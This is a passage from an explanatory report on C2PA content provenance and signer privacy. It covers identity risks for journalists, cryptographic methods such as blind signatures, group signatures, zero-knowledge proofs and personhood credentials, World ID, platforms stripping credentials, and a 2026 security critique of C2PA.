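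C2PA's table also lists a danger to private messages. A lookup service needs a database of fingerprints, and a government could order a messaging app to compare every photo on a user's phone with such a database before encrypting the photo. Apple once planned to scan iPhone photos in this way for child sexual abuse material, and a coalition of organisations urged the company to drop the plan. A messaging app can scan photos without a provenance system, but provenance databases would give it more pictures to search for.

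### Names as a condition of distribution

A government could pass a law against disinformation that ties reporters' identities to their digital tools, then use it to track down a reporter who has exposed official wrongdoing. WITNESS points out that a state could make journalists register with a national authority before they can sign their work, without any change to C2PA's specifications. The software could not distinguish this from a legitimate use, such as an agency requiring its own staff to sign by name.

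WITNESS considers a well-meaning regulator the more likely danger in the near term. For example, a law could require a trusted credential on all news video without mentioning names. If the only affordable tool in the country added the user's verified name, small newsrooms would publish their reporters' names to comply.

A law like this would identify people only if platforms refused unsigned or unnamed files and an issuer checked identities before granting certificates. Such a law would have precedents. C2PA notes that "fake news" laws in some places make journalists register their identity on social media, and that governments use such laws to suppress dissent. Using Content Credentials to enforce them is still a prediction.

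Masnick goes further than WITNESS, arguing that once a law makes provenance compulsory, adding an identity requirement becomes trivial and therefore close to inevitable. The laws so far provide limited support for this argument. The EU, California, China and India have all made marking compulsory, but none requires the user's name in the mark, and California even restricts the personal information that companies may collect. But the oldest of these requirements dates from 2022 and most took effect in 2025 or 2026, so the rules have had little time to expand.

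China's example also suggests that a state that wants names can get them more easily from platforms than from provenance records. Online services in China already verify their users' identities, so the authorities can ask a platform who posted a file. A signed name would help them most with files from elsewhere, such as a video that first appeared on a foreign site.

### Distrust of unsigned pictures

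Even without a law requiring signatures, people who value their privacy may have to sign their pictures if editors, platforms and courts start to doubt unsigned ones. C2PA calls this "implied falsehood" and rates it high on every scale it uses. It also warns of a "de facto two tier trust system", in which audiences believe large media companies that can afford the tools and doubt community newspapers that cannot.

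A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures are signed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news pictures are fake, and the forgers cannot get valid camera signatures. If cameras sign 5% of the 900 real pictures, 855 real ones are unsigned. An unsigned picture then has a 10.5% chance of being fake (100 of 955), hardly more than the 10% for a picture chosen at random. If cameras sign 90%, only 90 real pictures are unsigned, and the chance rises to 53% (100 of 190).

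Most material currently has no signature, so viewers should read very little into a missing one. C2PA gives the same advice and says it will be especially important if credentials become common, because some people will have good reasons not to use them. The advice will probably become harder to follow as adoption grows, because unsigned material will stand out more. A careful viewer would then have to ask how many people sign in the place the picture came from. Where nobody's phone signs photos, a missing signature still means nothing, even if 90% of photos in richer countries have one.

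Some of the people with the most to lose cannot easily sign their files. C2PA expects that signing tools will not run in pirated software, and a manufacturer may limit them to new devices. Other people sign their files but later lose the credentials. WITNESS (2026) reported in a letter to a California senator that, in its review of credentials on major platforms, one of the most common causes of loss was cropping or converting a file without replacing the broken credential. A platform that treated missing credentials as suspicious would often punish users for losses caused by platforms and editing tools.

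There are signs of pressure from platforms to sign files, though none amounts to a requirement. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) predicts that platforms may favour files of verified origin, as happened when the web moved from HTTP to its encrypted version, HTTPS. No general law forced website owners to switch, but browsers began to label unencrypted sites "not secure". The comparison is partly reassuring, because a basic HTTPS certificate proves control of a web address without requiring the owner's name. C2PA did not expect large social networks to require credentials, and it wants to warn them of the risks of doing so. The phone system is a less reassuring precedent, because call-blocking software may already count a missing signature against the caller.

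Employers are in a stronger position than platforms to require provenance signatures, because they choose the tools their staff use. C2PA rates the harm from workplace requirements as low to moderate, but that rating concerns artists who would have to disclose their techniques. The example of a filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA software is fictional. C2PA's evidence that creators might have to take part is an analogy with people who add keywords to their posts so that an algorithm ranks them higher.

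Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence does not require a signature to authenticate a photo, and testimony from someone who saw the scene can be enough. But a photographer who wants to stay anonymous cannot easily testify, so a court might give a signature the most weight in the cases where a link to her identity would be most dangerous.

### What investigators can do without signatures

Many people who fear exposure through a signature are already easy to identify in other ways. Provenance records would add different things to each of the existing methods:

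| Existing method | What the investigator needs | What a provenance record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo metadata | The original file | Evidence that nobody changed the time, place or device details after signing |
| Account logs | A company's help, a court order or a data breach | A number or certificate that leads from a stray copy to the right company or account |
| Phone location data | A data broker or phone company | More places and times to compare |
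| Writing style | Other texts by the same person | Nothing that identifies her if all users share a watermark key; strong proof if she signed the text with her own key |

A signature may add little to the risk when a photo still has its ordinary metadata, because a GPS position and the camera's serial number expose Mara whether or not anybody signed the file. But a signature makes it much harder for her to deny that the photo is hers by arguing that somebody edited the metadata to frame her.

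Account logs are often more informative than anything in a file, because they can contain names, payment details and private messages. An investigator who knows which account posted a picture has little use for its credential, but one who has only a copy from a group chat might have no other way to find out which company to approach.

Writing style can identify people even if they remove all metadata from their text. Claude named a journalist from 125 unpublished words without needing a signature, and stripping hidden characters from her text would not have protected her. But one success does not show how often such guesses are right. A journalist is also easier to identify than most people, because a model may have learned from years of her published work.

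Writing style is weaker evidence of authorship than a personal signature. If a program compared an anonymous letter with the writing of 100,000 people and wrongly matched only one in 1,000, it would still name about 100 innocent people. Matching a signature to a key that only one person holds would produce practically no false names, and a stranger could check the match in seconds. A government that wants a list of suspects may be satisfied with a style match, but a prosecutor would much prefer a signature.

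A writer who worries about her style could ask an AI model to rephrase her text, but the AI company might keep a record of the conversation.

Signatures therefore add the most information about people who have been careful, because other records don't already identify them. The human-rights organisation in WITNESS's scenario had removed its name and taken extensive precautions, and the name of its signing tool was one of the few clues left.

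### Opt-in design and the value of proof

C2PA's main reply to these fears is that its standard is open and opt-in. Under its guiding principles, the specifications must not require people who make statements about a file to identify themselves. The principles also rule out relying on a viewer program to hide private information, which tools should instead remove permanently. Since version 2.0, the core assertions cannot contain explicit personal information. The standard does not require anyone to store credentials online or let the public search them.

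These commitments have had practical effects, but they apply only to the people who write the specification. A legislature can ignore them, and a manufacturer can opt in on behalf of its customers, as Google does for everyone who takes a JPEG with a Pixel 10. In its harms model, C2PA acknowledges that states could abuse the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches".

Removing names in version 2.0 also disadvantaged small publishers. Earlier versions let a program sign on behalf of a person or organisation, and the signer did not have to be on any trust list. C2PA acknowledges that the change may make it harder for community media and individuals to sign their own work. A change that protects a photographer from exposure can therefore make her local newspaper more likely to publish unsigned pictures, which audiences may trust less.

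The strongest reply is that some people need to prove that what they filmed is real. WITNESS has worked with them for more than thirty years, on videos of violently dispersed protests, shelled homes and polluted rivers. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes the "liar's dividend": once people know that software can fake a video, a wrongdoer can more plausibly call a genuine one a forgery. WITNESS reports that officials and others now dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and that this has become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents.

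A signature made at the moment of capture could make such denials less convincing. It does not help the many witnesses whose phones cannot sign, and Castellanos and Santos concede that provenance helps only when it is present and survives. But a ban on signing cameras would not make a witness anonymous, because ordinary metadata, accounts and location data could still identify her, and it would take away one of her means of proof. She needs a way to prove where the footage came from without being identified.

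### WITNESS's position since 2019

WITNESS supports provenance systems and has helped build them. It set out its doubts in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a report on the dilemmas of systems that certify media as authentic, and C2PA later drew on that report when it rated possible harms. According to WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020), the group also co-wrote the Initiative's founding paper and assessed how the proposed standards would affect privacy and expression. It then joined C2PA and co-chaired the task force on threats and harms. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a set of slides, lists forced participation and the suppression of speech among the dangers.

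In testimony to the US Senate, WITNESS (2023) supported standard disclosures for content made with AI but wanted provenance for other media to be opt-in, a distinction it has largely kept to since. It asked Congress to prohibit personal data by default in both. In comments on the EU's draft rules in January, WITNESS (2026) similarly argued that companies should minimise and protect any user data they strictly need, and that nobody should expose or centralise it.

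A month after it released the surveillance report, WITNESS supported California's SB 1000 and asked for some of its duties to be stricter. It wanted AI systems that crop or resize a marked file to write a new disclosure linked to the original one. It also defended a rule that would end the licence of any developer who removed an AI model's disclosures.

The letter is consistent with WITNESS's distinction, because these duties concern AI-generated content and do not require a name. It is harder to reconcile with the warnings about profiling. A link to the original disclosure makes a file's history harder to lose, and the disclosure includes a unique identifier that a company could match to an account. In the letter, WITNESS did not object to the identifier or ask for limits on the logs connected to it.

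WITNESS has continued to ask for both transparency and privacy. In November, its *Tech and Advocacy* described its work with lawmakers in California and New York on provenance and the protection of personal data. Later that month, Castellanos and Santos proposed that any future "right to reality" should protect information about how people made content without revealing who made it. They also wrote that it must not create new burdens of proof for those least able to bear them, which would rule out treating a witness's video as false because her phone had not signed it.

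## Can cryptography prove an origin without naming anyone?

Cryptography can let a photographer prove that she belongs to a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which of its photographers she is. Related methods can show that a photo comes from a region without giving the exact position, or that an account belongs to a real person without giving a name. Few of these methods work with ordinary C2PA tools yet. Someone also has to check people before issuing the credentials, which can create new records about them.

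### An agency that does not want to know

Paquin, a security specialist at Microsoft Research, considers a photographer who documents human-rights abuses. She wants to sign her pictures as a member of a news agency because people trust the agency. But a hostile government would punish her if it learned her name. The agency also doesn't want to be able to identify her, because a court could then force it to name her. Suppose the photographer is Mara, and the agency has accredited her and 299 others.

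The agency could give all 300 members the same private key. Anyone checking a signature would then see only the agency's certificate, which today's C2PA tools could read. But if a thief copied the key from one phone, the agency would have to replace everyone's key. If a member signed a fake, the agency could not tell which member had done it.

Mara could instead create and sign her own pseudonymous certificate. People who want to check her photos would get it from a source such as her website. Paquin considers this useful only for someone like Banksy, an artist who wants recognition under a stable pseudonym. It doesn't suit Mara, because nobody vouches for her membership and the certificate links all her photos to one another.

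The agency could also issue a new certificate for every photo, as Google does for the Pixel 10. That would stop readers from linking Mara's pictures to one another, but if the agency kept a list of who received which certificate, a court could order it to look up the name. Paquin adds in an earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, that one-use certificates would be hard to deploy because they complicate key management. A photographer who takes 200 pictures a day would need to bring 1,400 certificates for a week without a connection.

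### Signing without looking

With blind signatures, the agency could approve Mara's one-use keys without being able to recognise them later. Mara disguises a number, the agency signs the disguised number, and she then removes the disguise. The signature remains valid. Chaum invented the method in the early 1980s for untraceable digital cash.

This example uses the small RSA numbers from Ana's message to Ben. The agency's public key is (33, 3) and its private key is (33, 7). Mara's software has created a new key pair for one photo, and the hash of the new public key is 4. She wants the agency to sign the 4 without seeing it.

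1. Her software picks a random blinding factor, here 2. It raises 2 to the 3rd power, which gives 8, and multiplies: 4 × 8 = 32. Mara sends the agency 32.
2. The agency checks that she is a member and signs 32 in the normal way. Since 32⁷ leaves a remainder of 32 after division by 33, it returns 32.
3. Her software divides by the blinding factor: 32 ÷ 2 = 16.
4. Anyone can now check that 16 is the agency's signature on 4, because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4.

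(The division doesn't always come out even. In general, the software multiplies by the number that undoes the blinding factor. For 2 that number is 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves 1, and 32 × 17 = 544 also leaves 16.)

The agency may have written down "Mara, 32", but this note doesn't help it link her to a photo it later sees with the numbers 4 and 16. Another photographer who wanted a signature on 5 and picked the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, since dividing 7³ by 33 leaves 13, and dividing 5 × 13 = 65 by 33 leaves 32. With real keys, practically any message could have produced any number in the agency's records.

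The agency can't see what it signs, so it should use this key for only one statement, such as "accredited photographer, December 2026". It can limit how many signatures each member gets per month, because it knows who requests them. But if someone signs a staged picture, the agency can't identify them or refuse them new signatures, which is a serious drawback for a business that depends on its reputation.

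At a security conference in May, Paquin presented an open-source prototype that uses blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs with C2PA, according to NorthSec's *Doxxing-proof authentic digital media* (2026).

### Groups with an opener

Group signatures make it possible to identify a dishonest member. Each of the 300 photographers has her own private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures, so a checker learns only that some member signed the photo. An "opener" has a special key that reveals which one, and the group can then cancel that member's key.

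The agency could split the opening key with a press union and a law firm abroad, so that all three would have to agree before anyone could identify Mara. This makes it harder for one government to force them to identify her, but together they still have the power that the agency in Paquin's example wanted to avoid. Ring signatures, a related method, have no opener. The signer picks a list of public keys and proves that she holds the private key for one of them.

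C2PA tools cannot check either kind of signature, because they expect an ordinary certificate.

### Proving possession of a hidden certificate

A zero-knowledge proof can use an ordinary certificate and then hide it. In a simple case, someone can prove that she knows a number without revealing it.

Suppose Mara's secret is 6. Her public key is 18, the remainder when 2⁶ = 64 is divided by 23. She picks a random number, 3, and sends Ben 2³ = 8. Ben replies with a random challenge, 2. Mara calculates 3 + 2 × 6 = 15, divides by 11 (because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here) and sends him the remainder, 4. Ben checks that 2⁴ and 8 × 18² leave the same remainder when divided by 23. The first is 16 and the second is 2,592, and both leave 16.

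An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, so he would succeed one time in 11. Real systems have so many possible challenges that guessing almost never works. Ben learns nothing about the 6, because he could have produced the same conversation alone by choosing the 2 and the 4 first and then calculating the 8. For a photo, the software computes the challenge from a hash of the file, so nobody has to be online to send one, and the proof is valid only for that photo.

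Mara's public key would still identify her, so she needs a larger proof that hides the key as well. It shows that she has a certificate from the agency, that the certificate was in force and that its key signed this photo. The published file no longer contains the certificate's serial number, public key or dates. Paquin notes that the proof can also hide which agency issued the certificate and show only that the agency belongs to a trusted group. If only four of the agency's photographers were in the city that day, naming the agency would leave four suspects, but listing 20 agencies might leave 60.

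Mara must create the proof on her own device, because if she sends the agency the original file to convert, its staff will see her certificate. The newsroom can do the conversion in another of Paquin's cases, where a news organisation wants to publish a signed video from a confidential source without exposing the source.

| | Pseudonymous certificate | One-use certificate | Group signature | Zero-knowledge proof over a certificate |
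|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker learns | The same key signed these photos | The issuer vouches for this signer | Some member of the group signed | Someone with a certificate from this issuer, or from one on a list, signed |
| What the issuer can link | Nothing, because there is no outside issuer | All photos, if it keeps records | Nothing, unless it has the opening key | Nothing from the published files |
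| Who can undo the anonymity | Anyone who connects one photo to the person | The issuer | The opener | Anyone who gets the original file and the issuer's records |
| How to stop misuse | Checkers stop trusting the key | The issuer revokes certificates and refuses new ones | The opener finds the member and the group cancels her key | Certificates expire quickly, and the proof can include a check against a list of cancelled ones |
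| Works with C2PA tools today? | Yes, but checkers have to add the certificate themselves | Yes | No | Only until the conversion |

A list of cancelled certificates helps if Mara reports a stolen phone, but not if a member stages a picture, because nobody knows which certificate to cancel.

Paquin has built a prototype of the last method. Its first step is an ordinary C2PA signature, but the converted file uses a signature algorithm and an assertion outside the standard, so existing checking programs would need changes to read it. He has also built a prototype with BBS, a newer signature scheme for credentials that list several facts about a person. The holder can reveal just one fact, such as her affiliation, with a new proof each time, and neither the issuer nor the checkers can link the proofs. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) proposes an extension for services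 that need to recognise a returning user.

C2PA could allow private credentials of this kind inside an identity assertion, but that alone would not make Mara anonymous. Paquin points out that the file must still contain the ordinary signature on the claim, with a certificate that could link her photos.

### A rough location instead of an exact one

Hiding the signer's identity does little to protect her if the file contains the location of her flat. C2PA's redaction can remove the location, but then readers lose the evidence that the photo comes from the right country. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, suggest replacing the location with a proof that it is within a certain distance of a public point, such as a city centre.

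The person preparing the photo for publication reads the position from the camera's credential and generates the proof. They then redact the position, leave its hash in the camera's signed claim, and add the proof to the file in a new credential.

The distance calculation has to follow the curve of the Earth. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, the program computes

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2),

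where Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The photo lies within distance R if *a* is at most sin²(R/2E), where E is the Earth's radius. Sines and cosines are expensive in this kind of proof, which works with additions and multiplications, so Awan and Collomosse replace them with polynomials. In their tests, 99% of the resulting errors were below 36 metres for distances within a city and below 7.6 kilometres across a continent.

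The proof took 0.64 seconds to generate on a laptop and 0.22 seconds to check, and it adds 768 bytes to the file. This would be practical for a newsroom. C2PA has no standard assertion for such proofs, so the prototype uses a custom one.

The measured proof is probably missing an important step, however. Awan and Collomosse define it as showing that a hidden position lies within the circle, and rely on the hash in the camera's claim to connect that position to the camera. To verify the connection, the proof would have to recompute the hash, which typically takes more than 20,000 equations with SHA-256. The whole location proof has 334. Without that step, readers would have to trust the publisher not to insert a false position. Adding the step would make the method much slower, since a proof with about 4,100 equations took 87 seconds in the same tests.

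As with ordinary redaction, someone could find the position by testing guesses against the remaining hash, unless the camera added random bytes before hashing. The proof makes guessing easier because it narrows the search to one circle.

Awan and Collomosse also warn about repeated questions. If an online service revealed whether a position was inside any circle a user chose, about 20 well-chosen questions could narrow a position known to within 50 kilometres down to a square 100 metres wide. A publisher can prevent this by releasing one proof and deleting the position.

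The method can also be applied to faces. An actor could register a numerical description of her face, and a company could check whether a picture matches it without seeing the description. Each proof took about 6.7 seconds. The method protects the description from theft, but the result could still identify someone. If a demonstrator had registered his face, anyone allowed to query the register could test whether he appears in a photo of the demonstration.

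### One credential per person

On a forum or in a public consultation, it may matter only whether a message comes from a real person and whether that person has already sent many others. Bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the FCC's 2017 consultation on internet regulation, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. The paper proposes a credential that shows that its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them.

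Such a system must limit each person to one credential per issuer and prevent anyone from tracing or linking what she does with it on different services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

Suppose Ana wants to join a forum. At enrolment, an issuer checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. It could use a passport, a tax number, a biometric scan or the word of people it already trusts. It then adds her public key to a list. Her phone keeps the private key and can later prove to the forum that this key matches one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which.

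Ana's phone also computes a nullifier, a number that depends on her secret and on the service, to prevent her from opening ten accounts. In the small example above, the secret was 6 and results were remainders after division by 23. If the forum's number is 3, Ana's nullifier there is 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16. A shop with the number 4 gets 4⁶ = 4,096, which leaves 2. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she used the secret from her credential, not an invented one. Ana produces 16 every time she tries to join the forum, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep her out after a ban. With numbers of realistic size, the forum and the shop cannot tell that their nullifiers belong to the same person.

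The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if the forum accepts five issuers, Ana can have five accounts. Adler and colleagues chose to allow this because a single issuer for everybody would have too much power, and five accounts are still far fewer than a bot operator needs.

A personhood credential doesn't prove that a human wrote a particular message. Ana could let an AI agent use her account, or sell access to someone who collects accounts from poor people. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" if services set no limits. The credential makes mass deception harder but does little to stop one person from using one account dishonestly.

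### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project. People enrol at an Orb, a device that photographs their face and both irises. World said in April 2026 that people had used the system more than 450 million times.

According to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), the Orb turns the iris pattern into a code of 12,800 bits, along with a mask that marks the parts obscured by an eyelash or a reflection. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so the system counts how many bits differ and treats a small difference as a match. It also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code in case the person tilted their head. With ten million codes in the database, one new scan requires 310 million comparisons.

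The system splits each code into shares and stores them on different computers, so that the codes aren't all kept in one place. For instance, to hide the number 5, it could give three computers the numbers 12, 30 and −37, which add up to 5. A single share reveals nothing about the code, but the computers can jointly compare codes without reassembling them. This protects people as long as most of the operators don't pool their shares.

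*BioBind* (2026), an analysis of the published protocol, notes that the protocol's security also assumes that operators follow the rules. A signed "no duplicate found" message proves who sent it, but not that the sender did the calculation correctly, so a dishonest operator might be able to let invented people through.

After enrolment, a website learns none of this. The project, formerly called Worldcoin, states in its documentation that nobody, including its own developers, can link a user across applications or learn her iris code. World ID 4.0, released in April, generates a new single-use nullifier for each verification, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. It also lets people recover a lost account, which was difficult in the older version because the credential was tied to one device.

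Some newer products give up part of this anonymity. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that on Zoom, the software compares the face from the Orb with a live selfie and with the video that the other participants see. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the person for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses. This can stop a fraudster who impersonates a company's finance director, but it links the credential to an employee's face and work account.

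### Objections to proof of personhood

Some people cannot enrol. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it hard to obtain or keep a credential. World's iris scan requires no papers. Its app is now available in more than 150 countries (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026)), but its strongest level of proof still requires a visit to an Orb.

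A larger system may also turn away more people by mistake. Suppose, using an invented error rate, that a comparison of two different eyes wrongly finds a match once in 100 billion times. With ten million people enrolled, a newcomer has about a 0.01% chance of being told that she already has a credential. With a billion enrolled, the chance is about 1%, if the comparisons are independent. Any system that compares each newcomer with everyone else therefore has to become more accurate as it grows.

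People also cannot replace an iris after a leak. Regulators have acted on how World collects this data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection "unnecessary and excessive" in 2024 and ordered World to stop. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data because it had obtained their consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippines issued an order for a similar reason, and Torpey lists further action in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. These are documented problems with enrolment, not evidence that anyone has broken the cryptography or traced what people did with their credentials.

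INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends that such systems keep biometric data only for live checks. This would prevent a leak, but a system that kept nothing could not recognise a person who came back for a second credential. Making credentials expire sooner would not solve this, because the system would have to check for duplicates again at each renewal.

The issuer decides who gets a credential and could shut people out. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) criticised World because a small team controlled it and 25% of its cryptocurrency went to that team and its investors. Services also gain power, because a forum that can enforce a permanent ban can enforce an unfair one. IPTF's *Resilient Plural Identity* describes a prototype that limits the issuer's power by keeping the list of members on a public blockchain, so members can still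 prove their status if the issuer turns against them. But an honest issuer also can't easily withdraw a credential from someone who obtained it by fraud.

The broadest objection is that anonymous proof makes it easier to ask for proof everywhere. A website that would hesitate to demand a passport might readily demand an anonymous credential. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World already offers its checks for dating profiles, concert tickets and document signing, and that it added tools for banks in October. World will also put Orbs in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan.

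Adler and colleagues argue that if the owners of honest AI agents can easily prove that a person is responsible for them, most will do so, and people will then suspect the agents without proof. They present this as an advantage, but the same reasoning applies to people, so a voluntary check may not stay voluntary. Someone who avoids the credential because she fears the issuer would look more and more like a bot. But they also argue that websites overrun by AI may otherwise demand legal names, which would be much worse for privacy. That is plausible, and it makes the case for these credentials strongest where they replace an identity check and weaker on sites that now require nothing.

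### What an investigator could still use

Suppose Mara publishes her photo with a zero-knowledge proof, and the system works as intended. The file no longer contains a certificate, so an investigator can't use one to link the photo to her wedding pictures. A court can't make the agency identify her from the proof, because the agency has no information that connects her to it. This protection is stronger than a promise to delete logs, because it doesn't depend on what the agency does later.

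The agency still has a list of its 300 members, and the government could question everyone on it who was in the city. If Mara enrolled the day before the photo appeared and nobody else had enrolled for months, the date alone might identify her. Her phone may also contain the original file.

Network records can identify her too, because the services that handle the photo see her network address. She can hide the address with an anonymity network such as Tor, but a credential can't hide it. Adler and colleagues warn that websites can track people through their browsers even if their personhood credentials are unlinkable.

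Even if a proof names no one, the content can identify the person who made it. A picture may show that only someone on a particular balcony could have taken it, and sensor noise or writing style can also identify the source. Cropping, blurring or rewriting can help, but may also remove evidence that readers need. The proof also doesn't show that the scene was real.

A government can't order an agency to hand over a link that does not exist, but it can ban systems without an opener, require agencies to keep a copy of every certificate and photo, or make platforms reject pictures without a name. Cryptography would still protect the photos Mara has already published, provided that her original files are gone, but she would depend on the law to protect any she publishes later.

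## How well do provenance signatures work?

Provenance signatures work best when a file goes straight from the signer to the person who checks it. Social networks remove most signatures, so they seldom reach readers. A 2026 security analysis found serious gaps in C2PA's guarantees. Experiments suggest that AI labels make people doubt some true posts as well as false ones.

### What platforms do with a credential

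In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube told viewers that anything was unusual. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

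Other tests counted how often platforms label AI content. The news site Indicator ran two of them, and Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, describe a newer one:

| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
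| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 36 (61%) |

Labelling has probably improved, but the tests used different files and AI tools. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. The September sample included at most one image and one video from each of ten tools.

Missing marks explain few of the September failures, since free checking tools could read a mark in 15 of the 17 files. Platforms often recognise one kind of mark and ignore another. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news photos, gives examples from the March test. Meta's AI tool marked its pictures with an ordinary metadata field. Instagram recognised the field in some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's.

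Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, users don't see the information. Cost may be one reason platforms remove credentials after reading them. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that credentials add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a service with billions of pictures.

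Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded many of their test files again. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect were still there. TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label, and some YouTube files also contained C2PA data. On the other platforms, a reader who sees an AI label has to trust the platform, because the file no longer contains the signature.

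The more services a file passes through, the less likely its credential is to survive. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mark's durability as the probability that a checker can still read it after the handling it is likely to get. If a photo passes through three services and each keeps the credential 90% of the time, the credential survives all three 73% of the time. If each keeps it half the time, it survives 12.5% of the time.

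Stripping signatures from pictures also makes it harder for analysts to link photographers like Mara to their other pictures, so California's coming ban on stripping could help those analysts as well as readers.

### Credentials on news photographs

Few published news photos have a credential for readers to check. Every month, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examines the main photographs on news sites around the world. On 1 November it found C2PA data in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40.

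IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that only 15 of 6,845 images had a credential in July. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or newspaper had signed any. Thirteen of the credentials were valid, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to a file that had changed after signing.

These figures don't show how often newsrooms check credentials before publication. A publisher's servers may remove the data when they resize a picture, and IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that its method can't easily distinguish a picture that lost its data this way from one that never had any.

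Reporters, including those at ProPublica and the Associated Press, have used DKIM signatures to check leaked emails. For pictures from social media, they may have to use a watermark instead. To find out whether Google's AI had altered an image the White House had posted on X, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini to look for SynthID, a watermark designed to survive reposting.

### The 2026 critique of C2PA

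In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of them are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the NSA. Krawetz was already a prominent critic of C2PA.

The group studied the specification, the programs that check credentials and C2PA's conformance programme. They also used formal methods, which test mathematically whether any sequence of steps could break a security rule. They identified two properties that C2PA claims and three more that they consider essential, and concluded that it achieves none of the five:

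| Property | What it should guarantee | Does C2PA claim it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Checkers detect changes to the signed record | Yes | Checkers may accept a key that the issuer has revoked |
| Weak file integrity | Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same |
| Time-stamp agreement | The signing device and the checker agree on the time | No | Someone can replace the time stamp unnoticed |
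| Validator consistency | Approved checking programs agree with one another | No | They sometimes contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | Checkers detect a change anywhere in the file | No | Some parts of the file are unprotected |

People have already forged credentials. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's program reported the signature as valid and another approved program reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

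Some of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA makes the revocation check optional because a program that queries the issuer reveals which certificate it is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would be more private, but C2PA forbids this. Apple uses a similar approach to downloading a full list, storing its list of revoked photos on the viewer's device.

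The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's GPS position outside the protected part of the file, so the photographer can delete it without invalidating the signature. But this also lets someone else insert a false position, and one approved checking program displayed the false position without a warning. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest protecting the whole file and adding a new signature each time something is removed.

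Credentials can also fail without any attack. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than this credential lasted.

Before the critique, C2PA had explained its reasoning on revocation in its *Security Considerations*, which describes optional status checks as a benefit of trusted time stamps. But the status reply that a camera stores with a photo shows only that nobody had reported a problem by then, so it would not expose a forger who used a stolen key before the issuer discovered the theft.

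The two sides also disagree about the conformance programme. Young and colleagues, who include C2PA's executive chair, describe it as a foundation for reliable checks. According to the critique, it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and does not inspect their source code. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

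The critique identifies weaknesses that a capable attacker can exploit, but it doesn't measure how many credentials are false. If an ordinary file's signing key is safe, a valid signature is still good evidence that the protected parts haven't changed. The unprotected location and the replaceable time stamp are more worrying for journalists, who often need to know where and when somebody took a picture.

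### When a credential and a watermark disagree

Suppose a social network strips the credential from an AI-generated beach scene. Ana finds the picture there, brightens it in an editing program and saves it. The program signs a new credential, which correctly records the edit but not the use of AI. The AI tool's watermark is still in the picture. Someone who checks only the credential or only the watermark will therefore learn either that the picture was edited or that AI generated it, but not both.

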